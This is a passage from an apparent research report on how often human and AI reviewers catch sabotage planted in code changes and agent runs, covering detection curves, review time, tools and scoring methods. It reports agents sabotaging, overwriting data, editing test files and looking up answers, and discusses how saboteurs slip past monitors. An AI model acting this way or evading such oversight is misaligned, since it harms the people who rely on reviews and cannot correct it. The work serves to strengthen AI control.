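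A test like this needs the employer's approval because it takes up working hours and puts the employer's systems at risk. But the employer can't consent to the research on behalf of its staff, especially if a missed flaw could count against them at their next appraisal. Researchers can reduce this problem by announcing the programme in advance, letting people decline to have their results used in research, and giving managers only group results. Open-source projects often have no single employer, so their leaders would have to approve the test and tell contributors that such tests may take place.

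Telling reviewers about the programme probably makes them more alert. Hundl and colleagues say that the gift cards made Houston's analysts hyperaware of the programme. If an announced programme stops after three months, the catch rate measured during it may overstate how much reviewers catch afterwards. In a permanent programme, the extra alertness is part of normal work, so the catch rate should include it.

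## Reviewers' experience, time and tools

A reviewer who knows exactly what to look for still needs time to find it. Redwood's auditors had ninety minutes for each item, OpenAI's contractors typically spent about fifty, and some experiments allow only five or ten. To apply a catch rate from one of these experiments to a faster or slower review, we need to know how the rate rises with review time.

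### The detection curve

Suppose a reviewer reads steadily with no idea where the flaw is, and has the same chance of spotting it in each minute until they find it. Lijo uses this assumption to work out how long people should spend checking an AI's work. The chance of finding the flaw within V minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw when one exists. The formula comes from search theory, and Lijo traces it to a 1946 report by B. O. Koopman for the US Navy.

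If κ is 60 minutes, a reviewer finds 22% of flaws in 15 minutes, 63% in an hour and 86% in two hours. The second hour adds less than the first because only 37% of the flaws are left to find.

According to this formula, a reviewer with unlimited time finds everything. That can't be right, because some reviewers don't recognise a flaw when they see it. Another hour of reading wouldn't have helped the developer in *Less is More* who approved of the weak password algorithm. We can allow for this by adding a ceiling, A, which is the share of flaws that the reviewer would recognise on reaching them:

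s(V) = A × (1 − exp(−V/κ))

A test with a single time limit can't show whether reviewers lacked time or knowledge. Imagine one group of reviewers with a κ of 60 minutes and a ceiling of 70%, and another group who would recognise every flaw but have a κ of 103 minutes:

| Time per item | Faster group, ceiling of 70% | Slower group, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15% | 14% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 44% |
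| 2 hours | 61% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 69% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 70% | 99% |

A one-hour test can't distinguish reviewers who need training from those who need more time. To tell them apart, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to two very different time limits, such as one hour and four hours. Even then, a detection rate that levels off over time doesn't prove that reviewers have reached the limit of what they can find, because progress also slows when the remaining flaws take much longer to find.

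### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the curve on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, not on people. The model checked financial briefs that each contained nine figures. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so Lijo measured its effort in lookups instead of minutes. He gave it 25 faulty briefs at each of four lookup limits. The last column shows the formula's values using his estimate of κ, 3.1 lookups.

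| Lookups allowed | Errors caught | Detection curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The curve fitted slightly better than a straight line, which is modest support for the curve. The first lookup was especially productive because the model could start with a figure that looked suspicious, and it picked the faulty line about twice as often as it would have by chance. Nine lookups also covered every figure in the brief, whereas someone reading a large codebase rarely runs out of things to check.

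Lijo also used the curve to work out when a reviewer should stop. Let q be the chance that an item contains a flaw, and L the number of minutes of later work that catching the flaw would save. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until:

V = κ × ln(qL/κ)

If qL is smaller than κ, checking isn't worthwhile. Suppose κ is 60 minutes and each catch saves 1,000 hours. A reviewer who believes that half of the items are sabotaged should spend more than six hours on each. A reviewer who puts the share at 1% should spend about two hours and twenty minutes, and one who puts it at 0.1% shouldn't check. A high base rate of sabotage can therefore inflate a study's catch rate by making reviewers work longer, as well as by making them more suspicious.

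The AI reviewer's effort depended on the error rate Lijo stated, though it nearly always checked everything or nothing. When he truthfully told it that 2% of briefs contained an error, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every figure.

Lijo then told the model that 3% of briefs contained an error, when 30% did. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in nine briefs, about three quarters of the errors. When it had the true rate, it missed none. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so all the extra misses came from checking less. Lijo also tried telling the model to treat the 3% rate as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

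The experiment tested one model, and its instructions stated the cost of each lookup and each missed error. People seldom have such figures, and Lijo says his results are not direct evidence about people.

### Developers overseeing a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with an obvious fault that failed the automatic checks, and one with a planted "silent" defect that passed them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read, run and edit it, or question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had performed.

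One silent defect was in a function that merged overlapping classes in a timetable. It used "<=" where it needed "<", so it also merged classes that were back to back. Another was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), but the rate varied widely:

| Condition | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|
| First round | 27.8% |
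| Second round, after feedback | 51.4% |
| Hardest task (timetable) | 8% |
| Easiest task (billing) | 75% |
| Beginners in Python | 16.7% |
| Intermediate programmers | 39.1% |
| Advanced programmers | 57.1% |

Participants did much better in the second round, but nobody did a second round without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The feedback may also have alerted participants to possible sabotage, since one said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. Participants made extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but in the second round more of those checks tested something the task required, and participants interpreted the results better.

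Whether people resolved a defect depended more on which defect they faced than on the round. One of the twelve people who faced the timetable defect resolved it, compared with nine of the twelve who faced the billing defect. A study that used only one of these defects could have reported a catch rate of 8% or 75% for much the same people.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The first average includes time spent fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that more time would have helped participants catch more defects. The tasks that took longest also didn't have the highest catch rates. The billing task took 6.1 minutes on average and the timetable task 8.7.

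Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had resolved the defect. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved it and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round it was 4.22 and 3.94. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 unresolved defects. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves about a point more thorough on the one they caught.

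Records of what participants did show that in six of the 71 cases they relied on the automatic checks alone, and in 23 they ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five they tested for a problem the code didn't have. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but didn't recognise it in five of those, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The five unrecognised cases are a small, direct measure of the ceiling in the detection curve, since these participants had found the evidence and still missed the defect.

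Seeing an obvious fault may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after the obvious fault, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks.

These defects weren't sabotage, but they resembled it in passing the tests and looking like finished work. Other researchers who plant sabotage can reasonably expect similar overconfidence and similarly large differences between flaws, but the 39% figure doesn't apply to sabotage. Every silent defect broke a written requirement that participants could check, while a saboteur can do damage that no requirement mentions. Also, nobody had warned the participants about a hostile agent, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

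### The first file and the last

Reviewers also divide their time unevenly within an item. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a Java change of five short files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One bug wrongly denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. The other was a missing "break" statement that caused overcharging for shipping to the UK.

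| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount bug was statistically significant. Most participants thought a bug's position had not affected whether they found it.

Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. With both bugs combined, they found 57% in the first file and 40% in the last. The detection curve, fitted to the 57%, gives 45% at 6.1 minutes, so shorter reading time could explain most of the drop. Tiredness, fading attention or chance could explain the rest.

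Yet participants who spent longer on the whole review were no more likely to find either bug. This doesn't refute the detection curve, because the participants chose how long to spend. Some may have been slow because they were struggling with the code and others because they were careful, and these two groups would affect the result in opposite ways. Researchers can only measure the effect of time properly if they set the time limits themselves.

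The same pattern appears in ordinary work. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 open-source projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after allowing for the size of each change. Code review tools usually list files alphabetically, so reviewers' chance of missing a flaw may depend partly on the name of the file that contains it. Researchers who plant one flaw in each item should therefore vary which file contains the flaw.

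### Does experience help?

In *Looks Fine to Me*, advanced programmers resolved more than three times as many silent defects as beginners, but the study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Years of experience matter much less among working developers. Fregnan and colleagues tested whether five measures of experience and recent practice were related to success on each of their two bugs. Only one of the ten comparisons was statistically significant, and the chance of getting at least one such result by luck alone is about 40%.

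Tufano and colleagues also found no significant effect of experience among their 29 developers, who had 3 to 35 years of it. Their figures imply that ten more years would multiply the odds of finding a planted issue by between about 0.55 and 1.3, so experience alone is unlikely to help much.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and developers with more experience weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the developers differed in how readily they reported a problem as well as in skill.

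These results are compatible. A beginner who can't follow the code will miss most flaws, but among people who can read it comfortably, finding a flaw depends more on knowing that kind of mistake. Someone can program for twenty years without learning that MD5 is unsafe. Researchers who want to know whether their volunteers resemble a firm's own reviewers should give both groups the same short test with known flaws, because matching them on years of experience proves little.

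### Tools for checking agents' work

Reviewing an agent trajectory can mean reading hundreds of steps, so companies build tools that summarise them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, on how well such tools help people find mistakes. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web to carry out tasks, and the researchers used mistakes it made on its own rather than planting any.

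In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once and supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The researchers used different tasks for each summary, though, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. Participants also spent longer with the list, about nine minutes per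 task, compared with about six and a half with each of the others.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into a new display and compared it with the original. They asked participants to take about five minutes per task. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain came because participants rejected fewer correct answers. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took 3.8 minutes with the new display, compared with 4.5 with the original. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the original.

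A tool can therefore save time and increase confidence without reducing misses. The studies were small and the errors weren't sabotage, but a company shouldn't assume that a display its reviewers like will help them catch a saboteur.

### Reviewing with an AI assistant

Reviewers can also let an AI look for flaws first. Tufano and colleagues had their developers review some programs alone and others with a review by GPT-4, which listed 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers found a median of 50% of the issues with or without it. If they had searched as well as usual and added what GPT-4 found, they could have expected to find roughly 70%. Instead, they kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it mentioned and found few other planted issues. They didn't save time either, because they had to check its comments against the code.

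In a third condition, developers received a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers presented as an AI's work. The developers usually reported all of them. So when reviewers have an assistant, their catch rate may largely be the assistant's. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the 50% figure is out of date, but a better assistant could make people even less inclined to search themselves. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

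Companies already use such assistants routinely. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the automated comments. Some comments were faulty or irrelevant, though, and developers took longer on average to close the requests.

A study that gives reviewers no AI tools underestimates how often a firm catches sabotage if the firm's AI assistant would flag it. The study may overestimate this if the assistant would miss the sabotage and the firm's reviewers have stopped looking beyond what it flags. Researchers should give reviewers the assistant they use at work, report what the assistant finds on its own, and repeat the test when the firm replaces it.

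### Time limits, fatigue and pay

Time limits can also bias a result in either direction. Suppose κ is 60 minutes and a study allows 90 minutes per item, which gives a catch rate of 78%. A colleague who approves the same change in five minutes has an 8% chance of catching the flaw, so the study overstates how often everyday review catches flaws. An auditor who spends a whole day on the change will find almost any flaw they can recognise, so the study's figure is too low for that kind of audit.

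The share of flaws a team catches depends on the time it spends on each item, not the length of the whole audit. A team that spends 40 hours on 200 changes has 12 minutes for each, and with the same κ it would catch only 18% of flaws. It could catch more by spending most of its time on the riskiest changes, if it can tell which ones they are.

Researchers often simplify the code so that participants can review it in a short time. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with planted faults, shortened each file so that participants could finish within ten minutes. The time limit makes flaws harder to catch, but the shorter file makes them easier to catch, so the detection rate could be higher or lower than in a review of the full file.

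The same researchers supplied no tests because they wanted to study how people read code. Real auditors can often run the code, which exposes flaws that are hard to see by reading. The single extra character in the timetable function is easy to overlook, but anyone who tries two back-to-back classes will see the wrong result. A study that only lets people read therefore understates how much such an audit would catch. It is a fairer test of reviews where rerunning the work would take too much time or computing power, as it may when an agent has spent a week training a model.

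Fatigue is harder to assess, because Fregnan and colleagues' experiment used five files, too few to measure the effect of a long day. Volunteers who review one change while fresh probably do better than an engineer on the eighth change of the afternoon. A laboratory session with dozens of items in a row could instead underestimate the catch rate at work if reviewers there take breaks. But long sessions don't always lead to more misses, since the radiologists who read 100 mammograms in about three hours missed fewer cancers than they had in the clinic. Researchers can measure fatigue by showing items in a random order and reporting the catch rate for early and late items separately.

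Pay affects how hard reviewers try and how readily they raise an alarm. *A Laboratory Experiment on Using Different Financial-Incentivization Schemes in Software-Engineering Experimentation* (Krüger, Çalıklı and colleagues, 2022) reports that software engineering researchers don't systematically pay participants according to performance. Fregnan and colleagues, for example, gave $5 to charity for each valid participant, whatever that person found. Such volunteers may try less hard than auditors whose jobs depend on the result, but harder than employees who face a deadline and get no credit for careful reviews.

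Reviewers who get a bonus for every catch can earn it by flagging everything. Krüger and colleagues' list of possible payments includes penalties as well as rewards, and their relative size affects how readily reviewers flag items. Suppose Ann, the imaginary reviewer with a d′ of 1.68, is in a study where half of the items are sabotaged. If she receives $10 for each catch and loses $10 for each false alarm, she earns most by catching 80% of the sabotage and flagging 20% of clean items. If a false alarm costs her only $2, she earns most by catching 96% of the sabotage and flagging 55% of clean items, although her d′ is still 1.68.

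## Scoring partial detection

Researchers can't count catches until they decide what a catch is. We can divide detection into five levels:

| Level | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|
| Suspicion | Says that something is wrong with the item |
| Place | Points to the planted change |
| Harm | Explains what the change would do |
| Intent | Judges that somebody made the change on purpose |
| Outcome | Stops the change or repairs it |

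Suppose researchers collect 100 reviews of sabotaged items. The reviewer suspects the item in 70 reviews, locates the sabotage in 50, explains the harm in 35, and calls the change deliberate in 25. The researchers could truthfully report a catch rate of 70%, 50%, 35% or 25%, depending on which of these they count as a catch.

The number of sabotaged changes stopped depends partly on how the firm responds to a reviewer's suspicion. The firm stops 70 of the 100 if it holds back every change that a reviewer finds suspicious, but only 35 if it acts only when the reviewer can explain the harm.

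Scores on real data can vary just as widely with the definition of a catch. Redwood's auditors scored 17% when a catch required fully identifying the flaw, but would have scored 55% if it had only required putting the chance of sabotage at 50% or more.

### Repairing sabotage as an honest mistake

Suppose a programmer deliberately leaves out the check on a quantity that users type in. A reviewer notices the missing check, assumes the programmer forgot it, adds it and approves the change. The reviewer has found the flaw, explained the harm and prevented it, but the firm still trusts the saboteur, who can try again.

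When a reviewer repairs a sabotaged change without suspecting the programmer, it should count as a catch in a study of how well review protects the code, but as a miss in a study of how well review exposes disloyal programmers. If reviewers repair 80% of sabotaged changes this way, a saboteur who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. If the first catch exposed the saboteur, the chance would be 20%.

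A reviewer can get a perfect score for recognising intent by calling every flaw deliberate. Researchers therefore need to include some harmful but honest mistakes and count how often reviewers call those deliberate too. If reviewers call 25% of planted flaws deliberate and 20% of honest ones, they can barely tell the two apart.

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested automated reviewers on malicious pull requests but did not score judgments of intent, because they assumed that a reviewer can't infer intent from a pull request. In the audit of Claude models, by contrast, Treutlein and colleagues required Bowman to identify the saboteurs but not each act of sabotage.

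### Flagging the wrong flaw

Suppose a reviewer rejects a sabotaged change because of an ordinary bug elsewhere in it. Under a lenient rule, this counts as a catch, but the programmer can fix that bug and resubmit the change with the sabotage still in it.

Chen and colleagues describe a real pull request whose code let users access other people's projects. A user could supply the identifier of a saved run, and the program didn't check that the run belonged to that user's project. An automated reviewer blocked the change, but only because of an unrelated problem with how the program displayed secrets.

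In the main comparison, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 malicious pull requests but identified the target flaw in only 16. The gap was largest for missing safeguards, where CodeRabbit blocked nine of 14 pull requests but identified the flaw in three.

Language models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False* (2026), models gave the wrong explanation for 725 (30.3%) of their 2,394 correct verdicts on whether code was vulnerable. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) puts the figure at about 60%, but it counts an explanation as flawed if it contains any invented or unverifiable claim, even if the model got the main cause right. *DREA* (2026) calls the share of correct verdicts with faulty reasoning the "Lucky Hit Rate". This rate may be higher or lower for human reviewers.

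If researchers have recorded only yes-or-no verdicts, they can use clean items to estimate how many catches were lucky. Let p be the chance that a reviewer notices the sabotage, and F the false alarm rate. If reviewers flag natural flaws equally often in sabotaged and clean items, and independently of whether they notice the sabotage, the share of sabotaged items they flag is:

H = p + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives:

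p = (H − F) / (1 − F)

In the example with 100 reviews, H is 70%. If the same reviewers flag 40% of clean items, p is 50%, which matches the 50 reviews in which the reviewer found the right place. The other 20 catches are no more than we would expect from reviewers who flag 40% of clean items.

### How exact the place must be

Requiring reviewers to point to the right place rules out many lucky catches, but only if the place is small enough. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 real code changes to software such as Firefox. Each change had introduced a vulnerability or, in a few cases, failed to fix one. The models got credit only for explaining the cause, and by that standard they found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities.

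In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but explained it incorrectly. For example, a nine-line change to the program curl could make it use memory it had already released. All eight models commented on the right file, but four said the program failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake.

Yang and colleagues also gave the models versions of the same changes with the vulnerability fixed. In about three quarters of these reviews, the model still reported a problem in a file that had contained the vulnerability. Giving credit for naming the right file would therefore have counted these reports as detections, even though the vulnerability was gone.

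A similar problem arises when radiologists mark tumours on an image. In *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of his online textbook, Dev Chakraborty suggests accepting a mark within 10 mm of the centre of a round lesion 10 mm wide. He warns against applying such rules rigidly and recommends asking an independent radiologist about doubtful marks. *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT* describes a stricter test in which readers outlined each lesion and their outline had to overlap the true one by at least half.

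For code, the planted lines or the function that contains them are usually a better scoring target than the whole file. A missing check leaves no line to identify, so the answer key should accept either the place where the check belongs or the place where its absence does damage.

### Scoring a reviewer who flags everything

A good scoring method should expose a reviewer who flags everything. Suppose half of the items in a study are sabotaged, each item has 20 functions, and the sabotage is always in one of them. Erin flags every item with complete confidence. She either points to one function at random or points to all 20. Here is how she does under six scoring methods:

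| Scoring method | Erin points to one function | Erin points to all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | 100% caught, 100% false alarms | 100% caught, 100% false alarms |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sabotage comes first in her list | 5% | 5%, if the order is random |
| LROC | 5% caught, area 0.025 | Not allowed |
| FROC | 5% of planted flaws, about 1 false mark per item | 100% of planted flaws, 19.5 false marks per item |
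| Area under the AFROC curve | 0.025 | 0.5 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, only the false alarm rate gives Erin away.

If reviewers state probabilities instead, researchers can draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold for an alarm falls. The area under the curve is the chance that a reviewer gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen sabotaged item than to a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Ann, the imaginary reviewer with a d′ of 1.68, has an area of 0.88, and Redwood's auditors had 0.59.

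The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on where a reviewer would set the threshold for raising an alarm. A reviewer who gives every sabotaged item a 2% chance of sabotage and every clean item 1% gets a perfect score, but would probably never raise an alarm. A reviewer who suspects a sabotaged item because of the wrong flaw also gets full credit.

Ranked lists are useful when a firm has time to investigate only a few suspected problems. Yang and colleagues report how often the first problem on a model's list was the real vulnerability. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities somewhere in its list, but put them first in only 46% to 56% of all cases. This is a range because the judge didn't always record which entry it credited. Every list has a first entry, even if the reviewer thinks nothing is wrong, so researchers also need to check whether the reviewer would raise an alarm.

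In a localization ROC (LROC) study, the reviewer rates each item and marks the single most suspicious place. A catch counts only if the mark is in the right place, so Erin scores 5%. The original method required a mark on every image. According to *Data format and reading LROC data*, another chapter of the textbook, most radiologists had difficulty marking images where they saw nothing suspicious, and researchers later relaxed the rule. With only one mark per item, LROC can't measure whether a reviewer would find a second planted flaw.

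Chakraborty argues that ignoring location also wastes data. An expert who finds the tumour and a novice who marks healthy tissue in the same image both get credit for calling the patient ill, so researchers need more readers or more images to show that the expert is better.

Free-response ROC (FROC) lets a reviewer make any number of marks and rate each one. The curve plots the share of planted flaws marked against the average number of false marks per item. Chakraborty compares the task to looking for the sun on a cloudy day. People who earn a dollar for finding it and lose nothing for mistakes will "fill up" the sky with marks. Erin can do the same by marking every function.

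The area under an FROC curve is hard to interpret because the number of false marks has no fixed upper limit. Reviewers also get no credit for correctly leaving clean items unmarked. *The FROC should not be used to measure performance* recommends alternatives such as AFROC, which uses only the highest-rated false mark on each clean item. The area under the AFROC curve is the chance that a planted flaw gets a higher rating than that mark. If Erin marks all 20 functions with equal confidence, she gets 0.5, the same as someone who marks nothing.

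These methods need some changes for code. A reviewer who marks a place away from the planted flaw may have found a real flaw that nobody planted, so researchers should count the mark as off-target but not as wrong. A mark in the right place doesn't show that the reviewer understood the harm, so someone still has to grade the reviewer's explanation.

### When a catch comes too late

A reviewer watching an AI agent work can catch sabotage in time to prevent the harm or only after it is done. Suppose an agent overwrites a dataset at step 30 and deletes the only backup at step 45. Flagging the overwrite before the deletion can save the data, but flagging it later can only help an investigation. If 50 of 100 reviewers flag the overwrite, 20 of them before step 45, the catch rate is 50% for investigation but 20% for prevention.

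In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) scored interventions by what happened next. Their agents handled refunds, recalls and stock records in a simulated online shop, and made unintentional mistakes. AI supervisors watched recordings of 62 failed runs and 25 successful ones, without knowing which were which. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let it go ahead or replace it, but could intervene only once per run.

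To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before the action, made the replacement, and let the same agent continue five times. They also replayed the agent's original action five times for comparison. The score was:

success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action − 5 percentage points

The comparison removes credit for runs in which the agent would have recovered anyway. A supervisor who never intervenes scores zero. Each interruption loses the supervisor 5 points, so one who stopped every run and repeated the agent's own action would average about −5.

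This method gave a very different picture from a count of alarms:

| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Successful runs interrupted | Average gain on failing runs, before the interruption cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
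| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

Gemini interrupted the fewest failing runs but achieved the largest gain, though its lead over DeepSeek could be chance. GPT-6.1 Sol interrupted every failing run and gained the least. It often stepped in early and told the agent to read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. When Canale and Soulis showed it the whole run and told it the run had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points. A test on finished runs can therefore overstate how well a reviewer would prevent harm during a run.

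The choice of step also matters. In one failed run, nine of 13 models chose to rewrite an email at step 43. With each rewrite, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent succeeded in none of five attempts, compared with three of five with the original refund. A rule that accepted any step within one of the right answer would have credited both corrections.

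Researchers could score human reviewers in the same way if they can restore the agent's environment exactly. They would have to adapt the scoring method for sabotage, because a saboteur may respond to a correction by doing the damage later. Reviewers should be able to stop the agent altogether, and researchers should record whether they do.

### Which actions count

Many actions in a sabotaged trajectory are harmless, so a reviewer who objects to one of them may not have found the sabotage. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) tested how soon a suggested reading order would bring a reviewer to misbehaviour in large collections of agents' actions. Within a trajectory, they counted only the actions that were themselves misbehaviour, such as changing a test file or looking up the answer in the project's history.

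In the three collections, the first action that was itself misbehaviour came at average positions of 1, 4 and 3 in the suggested order, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in a random order. Crediting any action from a trajectory that contains misbehaviour would have made both orders look better, because a trajectory with 50 actions, only one of them misbehaviour, would give a reviewer 50 ways to score instead of one.

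The position of the first hit measures how much a reviewer has to read before reaching misbehaviour, but not whether they would recognise it. Zhong and colleagues identified the hits with fixed rules. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent retrieving an answer from a project's history, the model called the retrieval a routine step. The measure also stops at the first hit, so it doesn't show how many other kinds of misbehaviour a reviewer would find.

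The answer key for planted sabotage should list every action that a reviewer could reasonably object to, and the last point at which an objection would prevent the harm.

### Grading the reviews

Researchers should write the scoring rules before reading any reviews, because it is tempting to accept a vague comment once they know how few reviewers did better. For each malicious pull request, Chen and colleagues wrote down the target flaw, acceptable ways to describe it, the evidence a reviewer had to give, and other findings that would earn no credit. If they changed a rule later, they regraded every review it affected.

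Graders have to know what was planted, but they don't need to know who wrote a review or what instructions the reviewer received. A grader who knows that a reviewer was asked to look for security problems may read "this looks unsafe" more generously. In Chen and colleagues' study, two AI graders assessed the reviews without knowing which system had produced each one. Two people then settled the graders' disagreements together and checked some of the cases where the graders agreed.

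Because the two people decided together, Chen and colleagues couldn't measure how often the two would have agreed independently. The same problem arises in *Lost at C* (2022), where three authors jointly searched anonymised copies of participants' code for security bugs. It is better for graders to score the reviews separately, report how often they agree, and only then discuss the differences.

Simple agreement can look impressive when catches are rare. If two graders each credit 10% of reviews at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with P for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected by chance:

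κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

If the graders agree on 90% of the reviews, κ is only 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Graders can also agree and both be wrong. Yang and colleagues' two AI judges agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports, and the researchers also checked samples by hand. They confirmed all 25 of the shared verdicts they checked and sided with the main judge in 21 of 25 disagreements. Such checks matter because AI judges can miss errors in a fluent explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* reports that a more structured audit found 87% of the reasoning errors that AI judges had missed in free-form explanations.

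Finally, researchers should report results at every level. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* is a good model, since it gives separate figures for recognising patients with cancer, clearing healthy ones and locating each tumour, as well as the area under the ROC curve and a score based on AFROC. In a study of sabotage, each catch rate also needs a matching measure of error:

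| Level | Catch rate in the example | Error to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | 70% | Share of clean items that reviewers flag |
| Place | 50% | Average number of off-target marks per item |
| Harm | 35% | Share of explanations that describe harm the code can't do |
| Intent | 25% | Share of honest mistakes that reviewers call deliberate |
| Outcome | Depends on the firm's rules | Share of clean changes that reviewers block or damage |

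Researchers can also publish the reviews and grades, as Yang and colleagues did, so that a firm that defines a catch differently can rescore the reviews.

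## Checks against misses in real working systems

Even with careful scoring, an experiment's catch rate is only a prediction about real work. An obvious test is to count the flaws that real reviewers miss and compare that number with the prediction.

Records contain only the misses that somebody later discovered. Suppose reviewers catch 50 acts of sabotage and 10 more come to light afterwards. The catch rate in the records would be 83%, but if another 90 acts never come to light, the true rate is 33%. Skilled saboteurs make this worse, because a firm records fewer misses when sabotage is better hidden, and so looks safer than it is.

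Ordinary security flaws are easier to study than sabotage. They are much more common, and many people look for them after release.

### Security flaws in Chromium OS

*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared security flaws that reviewers caught with ones they missed in Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks. Other developers have to review and approve every change to Chromium OS.

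To find vulnerabilities that reviewers had caught, the researchers searched the comments on 404,878 reviews for 105 words such as "overflow" and "race". They read the 7,572 matching comments and kept the 516 reviews in which the reviewer had pointed out a possible vulnerability, the code looked vulnerable, and the programmer had accepted the point.

To find misses, they started with 591 security flaws that the project had fixed and kept the 239 whose fixes had gone through its own review system. They then used the project's history to trace each flaw to the changes that introduced it, and checked the results by hand. This gave them 374 changes, all of which reviewers had approved.

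Reviewers caught security flaws in 516 of 890 reviews, or 58%. Dividing 516 by 516 + 239 would give 68%, but that calculation wrongly adds a number of reviews (516) to a number of flaws (239).

The 58% isn't a catch rate either, because nobody knows what share of the catches or the misses the researchers found. They couldn't include flaws that nobody had discovered yet, and they overlooked catches where the reviewer used none of the 105 words. If they found a share a of all catches and a share b of all misses, the true catch rate is:

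(516/a) / (516/a + 374/b)

Here is the result for a few values of a and b:

| | All misses found | Half of misses found | A tenth of misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All catches found | 58% | 41% | 12% |
| Half of catches found | 73% | 58% | 22% |

The same records are consistent with every figure in the table.

Paul and colleagues designed their work as a case-control study, a method from medicine. Medical researchers recruit one group of people with a disease and another without it, then compare their pasts to find what distinguishes the two groups. Such a study can't show how common the disease is, because the researchers choose how many ill people to recruit.

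The same reasoning works for code review. The recorded odds of a catch are a/b times the true odds. If a/b is the same for two kinds of change, it cancels out when we divide the recorded odds for one by the recorded odds for the other.

### What separated the catches from the misses

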